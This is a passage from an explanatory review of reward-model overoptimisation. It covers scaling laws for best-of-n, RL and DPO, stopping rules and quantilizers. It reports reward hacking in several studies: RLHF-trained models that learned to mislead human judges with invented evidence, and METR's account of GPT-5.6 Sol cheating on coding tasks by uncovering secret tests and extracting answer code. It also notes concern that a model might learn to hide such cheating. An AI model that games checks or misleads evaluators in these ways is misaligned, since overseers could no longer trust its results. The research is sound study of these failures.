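With β = 0.2, a developer could easily pass the turning point, but reaching net harm would take 200 billion responses to one prompt, which nobody would draw. Halving β to 0.1 puts even the turning point out of practical reach. A moderate improvement in a proxy can therefore stop it from failing in practice, even though it would still fail in theory under strong enough optimisation.

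The curve is also very flat near its peak. With β = 0.2, the gain reaches 90% of its maximum at about 50 draws and stays above that level until about 137,000. At 60,000 draws, more than forty times the number at the peak, the gain is only 7% below its maximum. A developer who stopped at 50 draws would lose only about 10% of the maximum gain and would have a wide safety margin before overoptimisation began.

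For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at the turning point is β × exp(α/β − 1). It falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), where net harm begins. This is e times the value of d at the turning point, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the turning point is at 20 nats and net harm begins at 148 nats.

Reinforcement learning can go that far. The 2020 summarisation experiment reached a KL divergence of 250 nats. The compute needed to draw more responses limits the damage that best-of-n can do, but reinforcement learning lacks this protection. The exponential also makes the turning point very sensitive to the proxy. If β falls from 0.4 to 0.35, the KL divergence at the turning point rises from 20 nats to 41.

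### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies performed better in the 2022 experiments. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy and vary only β, which fell as the proxies grew. They could therefore predict a proxy's peak gold reward from its size. The trend covers proxies with at least 3 million parameters. They left out two smaller proxies because these did little better than chance and did not fit the trend.

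More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence for their suspicion that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and data.

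*Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) reports a similar effect of data outside language, in policies that generate the movements of several agents at once. With only half a ranking per training example, performance got worse as the policy moved away from the base policy. With more rankings, performance was better at the same KL divergence from the base policy, but it still fell eventually as the divergence grew.

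Policy size had less effect than one might expect from Yudkowsky's argument, which implies that a stronger optimiser should find a proxy's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy score and gold reward. The comparison covers only two sizes and only the damage at a given KL divergence. A more capable system might still do more harm if it moved further from the base policy or had more ways to act.

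### Reading α and β as kinds of failure

Gao and colleagues link α to regressional failure and β mainly to extremal failure, two of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. Under both methods, the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. If it rises by 1.5 for each unit of d and α is 1, a third of the apparent gain is missing from the start, which is the regressional part. Extremal failure occurs when the policy moves into responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. On this reading, β falls as proxies grow because larger proxies are more robust on unfamiliar responses.

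The first half of this reading fits the normal model well, because independent normal error produces a constant shortfall and no reversal. The second half is less certain, because the experiments did not separate the mechanisms and a reversal does not require unfamiliar responses. In Gans's example, the reversal came from an output that the base policy already produced one time in fifty. Kwa and colleagues also attribute the measured reversals to errors that depend on true value, which could occur on familiar responses too. If β comes from unfamiliar responses, retraining the proxy on newer responses should reduce it, but retraining would not remove an error that the judges make everywhere.

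### Methods without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on recorded preferences. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL divergence penalty multiplies each response's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/penalty weight). Solving for the reward gives

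reward = penalty weight × log(new probability / base probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until its implied rewards fit people's choices. The policy and the proxy are then the same network.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained policies of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty weights for each. In place of the gold model, they used GPT-4 to judge how often a policy's summary beat the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under weak penalties, most policies did best after a quarter of the training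 data and got worse on the rest.

Policy size mattered more here than in the 2022 experiments. The smallest policy began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no over-optimisation. The two findings are consistent because Gao and colleagues varied the policy and the proxy separately, whereas in DPO and related methods a larger policy is also a larger proxy. Larger proxies have later turning points in both studies.

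Rafailov and colleagues explain why the problem persists without a separate reward model. Preference data cover only a tiny part of the possible responses, so many policies fit the data equally well. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one preference for the first over the second and one for the reverse. If the base policy gives those two equal probability, the best fit keeps them equal but places no limit on the third. A policy that gives the third response 99% of the time fits as well as one that never gives it. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability to sequences that were not in the data.

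Long answers account for only part of the problem. A version of DPO that corrects for length also over-optimised, perhaps more severely. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied rewards in predicting people's choices had little or no correlation with the quality of the summaries. A developer watching only the training statistics would therefore have trouble finding the turning point.

### How the amount of data limits the gain

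Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data as neatly as that of proxy size, but in September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for it. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws, or about 8 nats, to 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

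This peak gain closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. The next table shows the fits for the smallest proxy. R² is the share of the variation in peak gain that each formula accounts for.

| Peak gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out peak gain growing in proportion to M or √M. The difference between √(log M) and log M is statistically significant for both larger proxies, but not for this one. The two formulas are hard to tell apart over this range because every doubling of the data adds the same amount under log M, while under √(log M) the doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons still adds about three quarters as much as the doubling from 600 to 1,200.

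The results held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, log M fitted very slightly better, but again the difference was not significant.

The number of prompts in the experiment grew with the number of comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gain may therefore come partly from the wider range of prompts, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see less improvement.

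Aouad and colleagues derive the square root of log M from a simple model. True rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible responses suits any given prompt. They prove that no policy with a KL divergence of at most K, trained on M comparisons, can gain more than

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

on average over the base policy. The formula combines two limits:

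- **Pressure.** Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, a policy that stays within K nats of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K).
- **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy knows nothing about any other response, so its best hope is to pick the best of these. The best of N independent normal values lies on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 allows for falling back on an average response.

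More optimisation pressure helps only while K is the smaller of the two quantities, so the bound suggests setting K to about log(1 + 2pM). Suppose, for example, that one response in a thousand suits a given prompt.

| Comparisons (M) | Matching KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible gain (in units of σ) | Best-of-n draws at that KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 30,000 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 165 |
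| 300,000 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1,600 |
| 3,000,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 16,000 |

Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many draws. The extra gain shrinks with each step. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that achieve about 70% of the limit for a fixed p and large amounts of data.

The bound becomes flat past the matching point, which would mean a plateau rather than a reversal. The proxy in the proof is calibrated, so optimising it harder cannot lower expected true value. If true value falls when a real proxy is optimised harder, something outside this model must be responsible, such as poor calibration. The experiments tested how high the peak is but did not test whether it occurs where the bound suggests. Since nobody knows p for a real system, developers can use the advice to decide how fast to raise the pressure as their data grow, but not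 where to start.

### Judges that write their verdicts

Many developers now use language models as judges, which output a preference in words, instead of reward models that output a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied such judges in story writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories had more votes on Reddit, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained smaller judges, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate it, and some of these reasoned before answering. They then used the smaller judges' preferences to train policies with DPO, on fresh pairs of stories at each step. The gold judge compared the resulting policies, and they converted its preferences into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

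On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered immediately did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak ratings. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause of these differences.

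A separate test compared successive versions of one reasoning judge. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. As in Gans's example, accuracy on ordinary outputs was a poor predictor of the results of optimisation.

When training stops can determine which proxy produces the better policy. In another comparison, a policy that learned from a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by the end of the run. A policy that learned from the same model without the special training ended at 542, even though that model was the worse proxy and its policy had been behind for much of the run.

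These experiments also seem to contradict the 2022 finding about policy size. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, the next largest at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run, at about step 460. But steps do not measure KL divergence, and the largest policy may have moved away from its starting point faster, in which case both findings could be true.

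Many runs show no clear turning point. The six configurations with the highest ratings all peaked within about the last 40 steps, so longer training might have raised their ratings further or revealed a decline. Over the range Raychev and colleagues tested, reducing the weight that keeps the policy near its starting point generally raised the gold rating.

### Curves from human ratings

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. To imitate optimisation, they gave more weight to the items that a proxy scored highly and calculated how much the average human rating rose. In some tests the proxy was one person's ratings, and the average of the other people's ratings stood for true value. In others the proxy was GPT-4o or a reward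 model.

They prove that for small amounts of optimisation, the gain is approximately

A × √(KL divergence) + B × (KL divergence)

which has the same form as the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Here, though, both coefficients follow from the ratings without any optimisation. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and rating, times the standard deviation of the ratings. B depends on whether items with extreme proxy scores, at either end, have better or worse ratings than average, with a correction for lopsided proxy scores. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore have different curves.

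Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Including B reduced the average error by 6% to 34% compared with using A alone, though the smallest reduction could be due to chance. This suggests developers could forecast the benefit of mild optimisation from a few hundred human ratings.

The forecasts cover only KL divergences up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 reaches 0.19. Choi and colleagues stress that a negative B means the gain is starting to level off, not that it will later fall. Gans's original proxy shows that such a forecast can be accurate in this range and still badly misplace a reversal. For that proxy, A is about 0.194 and B about −0.008. At 0.10 nats the formula predicts a gain of 0.061, and the actual gain is 0.059. Extrapolated further, the formula puts the turning point at about 139 nats, although no policy in the example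 can be more than 3.9 nats from the base policy. The actual turning point is at about 0.6 nats. The output that causes the reversal is too rare to affect A and B much, but its probability grows quickly under optimisation.

Choi and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO, using a second reward model in place of human raters. The policy gained only about half as much as ideal reweighting would have at the same KL divergence.

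Few curves with human judges exist between these very small amounts of optimisation and the heavy optimisation of 2020. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that collecting human feedback throughout training is infeasible. The researchers instead checked their automated judge by hand at 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps. The judge's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reasonable agreement, but two of the researchers did all the human scoring, and 24 steps reveal little about rare failures.

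### How far the curves can be trusted

The 2022 formulas assume that every proxy eventually fails, so they cannot be evidence that it does. Whenever β is positive, both formulas send the gold reward to minus infinity as d grows. This is impossible under best-of-n, because the average reward cannot fall below that of the worst response the base policy can produce. The formulas must therefore stop holding at some point, but the measurements do not show where. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain at 60,000 draws is only 7% below its peak. A curve that dipped by 7% and then stayed level would look much the same up to that point, but the gold reward would never fall below its starting value.

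The choice of formula also affects where net harm would begin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted their results about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. If the turning point is at 10 nats, net harm would begin at 40 nats under the best-of-n formula and at 74 nats under the reinforcement learning formula.

The gold reward is the output of a model. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model rated the answer about potholes above "A sponge", though most people would consider the sponge correct. Raychev and colleagues also examined policies trained by a judge that answered at once. In one setting, the policy of this kind that the gold judge rated highest began 94% of its stories with the same line, and a reader who wanted varied stories might not rate it so highly. They also had a different model compare stories from policies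 trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose the stories from policies whose judges answered at once in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the original ranking.

Errors in the gold model can distort a curve in either direction. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, the gold reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Gao and colleagues say their results might not carry over to human judges partly because reward models can be correlated with each other. The same weakness affects a method described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in which developers split their preference data in half, train a reward model on each half, and optimise against one while checking with the other. A mistake that the judges made throughout the data would appear in both models. On the other hand, strongly optimised responses may be as unfamiliar to the gold model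 as to the proxy, so some of a measured decline could be the gold model's error.

Finally, a curve describes only the policies used to produce it. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for policies that could. They also raised the possibility that manipulation begins abruptly, in which case a smooth trend fitted to weaker policies would not predict it.

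## Proxy failures that begin early or suddenly

If manipulation can begin abruptly, a system may pass from mild to harmful optimisation without warning. The usual expectation, as Wang and colleagues describe it, is that a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training and stops doing so under strong optimisation. This is only one of three patterns:

- Late, gradual reversal: true value rises, levels off and then falls slowly. The smooth curves for reward models have this shape. A developer who measures true value from time to time can see the gains shrink before they become losses.
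- Sudden drop: true value holds up until optimisation pressure or the system's capability crosses a threshold, and then falls sharply. Measurements taken below the threshold may give no warning.
- Failure from the first step: true value stagnates or falls as soon as optimisation begins, so no amount of pressure is worth applying.

The claim that mild optimisation is safe is mostly right when optimising a proxy helps at first and does harm only later. If performance drops suddenly, the claim holds only below a threshold that the developer may not know, and it is false if the proxy fails from the first step.

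### Sudden drops in simulated tasks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found sudden drops in small reinforcement-learning systems. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies weighted the right considerations wrongly, some replaced the goal with a related quantity, and one measured traffic only near a junction.

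They treated a more capable system as a stronger optimiser. Their main experiments increased the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In separate checks, they varied the training length, the precision of the system's actions and the quality of its observations.

Larger models achieved a lower true reward with five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases, three in traffic and one in the pandemic task, the true reward fell abruptly and the system's behaviour changed with it. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

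In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true goal was mainly a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller models merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the car on the ramp stays still and the others drive at 30, the average is about 28.6, but the stopped car never arrives. A car either merges or doesn't, which may help explain why the behaviour changed suddenly.

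A simple test might have shown that this proxy was flawed. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy, and this was the only case they tested in which it was negative. In most of the others, the correlation was clearly positive in the first 1% of training and remained so, though somewhat lower, in the trained model. True reward could still fall as models grew, so a good correlation on ordinary behaviour offered little protection against proxy failure, as in Gans's example.

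Two of the five failures also depend on what counts as the true goal. In the pandemic task, larger models imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They failed because the true reward included the political cost of acting before the public could see a problem. In the insulin task, where the decline was not abrupt, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Larger models reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, though a patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the lower risk.

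The abrupt falls occurred between models of different sizes, each trained separately. They are evidence that replacing a model with a larger one can be risky, but not that true reward collapses partway through a single training run. Whether a proxy fails can also depend on how optimisation is increased. Pan and colleagues, summarising the effects of model size, classed as harmless an Atari proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. When they trained a system for longer on a proxy with this flaw, its true reward rose and then fell.

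They also tested whether a developer could detect bad policies automatically by comparing a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted model. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing gives 50%. All of this work used tiny networks (the trusted model in the merging task had a single hidden layer of four units), so it shows that sudden drops can happen but not how often they happen in large language models.

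### What happens at a boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation of why true reward can rise and then fall. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The points for all achievable policies form a solid shape with flat faces, because no frequency can be negative and the frequencies must be consistent with how the environment moves between states. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function has one direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

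Suppose training starts inside the shape and always takes the steepest route to a higher proxy reward. If the directions of the proxy and the true goal are less than 90 degrees apart, true reward also rises at first. When the route meets a face of the shape, the policy can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. True reward may then keep rising or start to fall.

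A flat field makes this easier to picture. The proxy rewards walking east and the true goal rewards walking north-east, so the angle between them is 45 degrees. Each metre east raises the proxy by 1 and true reward by 0.71. The walker then reaches a straight wall and slides along it. What happens next depends on the wall's angle, given here as the direction that points straight through it:

| Direction straight through the wall | Proxy gain per metre along it | True gain per metre along it |
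|---|---|---|
| 30° north of east | 0.50 | −0.26 |
| 60° north of east | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 30° south of east | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Only the first wall causes a reversal, because it deflects the walker 60 degrees south of east, more than 90 degrees away from north-east.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest route. Each new face the route meets can turn it further from the proxy's own direction, which raises the risk of losing true reward. This supports the view that strong optimisation is more dangerous than mild, but the change from gaining true reward to losing it can still be sudden, because the route can turn a sharp corner at a new face.

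The same geometry shows that the method of optimisation affects how early a proxy fails. In Gans's example, the policies form a triangle because the probabilities of the three outputs add up to 1. A short calculation shows that, within this triangle, the directions in which his original proxy and true value rise fastest are exactly 90 degrees apart. The steepest route for the proxy from the base policy therefore leaves true value at 0.743 while it moves probability from B to both A and C. Once B has none left, the route moves probability from A to C, and true value falls to 0.4. Best-of-4 with the same proxy raised true value to 0.844. Best-of-n multiplies the probability that an output already has, so the rare output C gains little at first, whereas the steepest route adds probability to rare outputs as readily as to common ones.

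### How often true reward fell

To find out how common reversals are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to produce ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with pressure ranging from weak to almost maximal.

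True reward fell at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. This is strong evidence against the claim that optimising an imperfect proxy always ends up lowering true reward. Skalse and colleagues had proved that an imperfect proxy almost always misranks some pair of policies, but in about four out of five experiments, optimisation did not encounter such a pair. Small falls were much more common than large ones.

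The figure of 19.3% depends heavily on how Karwowski and colleagues chose the rewards. Many of the proxies were blends that contained the true goal, which kept them close to it. Few would have pointed away from the goal at the start, so the experiments hardly cover failure from the first step. Proxies further from the goal tended to cause larger falls and earlier peaks, although both relationships were loose. The number of states made no significant difference, which is some reason to expect reversals in larger environments too, but we can't infer from this how common they would be for a reward model trained on human preferences.

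### A rule for stopping early

The geometry also leads to a rule for when to stop. The developer must first put a limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true goal. Training should then stop before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

In the field example, the proxy's vector has length 1 and θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The walker goes east until the wall, because the proxy gain in that direction is 1 per metre. The rule is correct at the first two walls in the table, stopping the walk at the first, where the gain falls to 0.50, and continuing it at the second, where the gain is 0.87. At the third, the rule stops the walk although true reward would have risen by 0.97 per metre, because the developer knows the size of the angle but not which side of the proxy the true goal lies on.

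Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, this stopping point gives the best worst-case result on the route for any true goal within the angle. In their experiments the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also sacrificed some true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in random environments to about 44% in a task where the system had to avoid a cliff. The median loss in random environments was only about 0.1%, so the loss was almost nothing in half the cases and large in others.

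If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by asking experts to judge some behaviours directly. They also describe a procedure in which training pauses at the stopping point, the developer obtains a better proxy, and training resumes. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the proxies keep improving until they match the goal. For language models, even measuring the distance between policies in this way would take a lot of resources and give noisy results.

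### Models that learned to convince people

The stopping rule protects a developer only if the first steps help. As in the Goldilocks theorem, this depends on a positive covariance between the proxy score and true value. The covariance may be close to zero when judges cannot tell good work from work that looks good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a system optimises for such judgements in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. Correctness could be checked independently in both tasks. Careful readers without a time limit had settled the answers to the questions, and programs had to pass an average of 34 tests each.

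Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with each of two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

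They then asked 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them which outputs came from the trained model. The judges had up to 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. Approval rose in every setting, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate in the next table is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
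|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the proxies caused the problem.

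### The dispute over this result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the experiment produced much of this effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. When they ran the original code, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

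Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model but shortened the passages and gave the reward model no passage, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy score rose.

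They repeated only this setting, and they did so without the human judges. The programming code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers, who stand by their claim. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many developers shorten inputs during training.

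The two results are compatible because only one of the reward models had the passage. The model without it could hardly distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, so the remaining way to raise the score was to argue more persuasively. The model with the passage could favour correct answers, and optimisation improved accuracy. Early failure therefore seems most likely where the judge lacks the information or time to check the work. It is unclear how often this happens in commercial training, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues is weak evidence either way.

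*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split between approval and honesty. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Like the human study by Wen and colleagues, this study compares a model before and after training, so it cannot show when approval and honesty separated.

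### Tracking both rewards through training

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately crude proxy reward. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Sahoo and Shenk recorded both rewards throughout training.

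The proxy score climbed steadily from −0.5 to 1.7. True reward stayed near zero from the start, with no early period in which both rose. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and true reward 0.03.

Although the curve is flat, the model largely stopped giving usable answers. On 320 test questions, it gave a properly formatted answer 90% of the time before training and 10.9% afterwards, and its overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. These figures imply that the signed true reward fell only from about 0.10 to about 0.03, because a model that rarely answers scores about zero, and so does one that guesses at random. Whether the outcome looks like a plateau or severe net harm therefore depends on how the researcher scores responses without a properly formatted answer.

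The token limit may explain this failure. The model could write at most 256 tokens, and its answer had to come last. The proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit, so responses grew until the answer no longer fitted. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself, and they suggest testing this with a higher limit. The experiment shows that failure from the first step is easy to produce when a proxy ignores correctness, but not that reward models trained on preferences behave this way.

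### Cheating in the measurement of a current model

The gap between a score and the performance it should measure also appears in far more capable systems. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported on its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

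METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The estimated time horizon depends on how one scores those attempts:

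| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its behaviour are the same. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass the checks by any means. Counting it as failure comes closer to measuring the intended performance, but may underestimate what the model could do honestly, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate all three figures.

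These numbers describe one finished model under three scoring rules. METR did not vary how hard the model was optimised, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether cheating began early, late or suddenly in training, or whether more training made the model's honest performance worse. To plot true value against optimisation pressure, researchers would have to test versions of the model saved at different points in training. They would also have to keep the tasks and instructions the same, because according to METR, the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

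Researchers would also need to detect cheating equally well in every version of a model. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. A plot of detected cheating would then show an improvement when the model had only become better at hiding it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

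## Ways to keep optimisation below the point of harm

Developers who cannot remove a proxy's errors can still limit the damage by reducing the optimisation pressure or by improving the proxy so that its turning point comes later. Most methods for reducing the pressure keep the optimised policy close to the base policy. These methods differ in how they measure closeness and in what a developer must know to use them.

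### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper as an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions a base policy might take by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, measured by probability under that policy. With q = 0.01, a developer could approximate this by drawing 1,000 responses from a language model and returning one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

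No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ expected harm of the base policy / q

Suppose one in 1,000 of the base policy's responses is harmful. With q = 0.01, at most one in ten of the quantilizer's responses is harmful. The rate reaches that limit only if all the harmful responses are in the top 1% by proxy score. If harm is unrelated to the proxy score, the rate stays at one in 1,000. The developer can calculate the limit without knowing anything about the proxy's errors.

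A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers Taylor's optimality theorem the important part of her work. Roughly, if we know only that the base policy's expected harm is limited, no method achieves a higher proxy score than a quantilizer under the same worst-case limit on harm. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the response whose probability has risen by the largest factor, so we must cap that factor. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score under the cap by raising the probability of the highest-scoring responses by the full factor and dropping the rest.

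A quantilizer can still have a turning point. The next table shows a quantilizer applied to Gans's original proxy, on which the worst output, C, scored highest.

| q | Probability of C | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.02 | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.400 |

The peak of 0.880 is higher than the 0.844 that best-of-n reached with this proxy, but net harm begins once q drops below about 0.064. The guarantee holds throughout, since the probability of C never exceeds 0.02/q, but it becomes too weak to be useful as q shrinks.

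The bound also requires that harm is never negative. Suppose half of a base policy's trades gain $1,000 and half lose $1,000. The average loss is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could pick only the losing trades. To apply the bound, we must count each gain as zero harm. The average harm is then $500 per trade, and the limit is $500 / 0.5 = $1,000.

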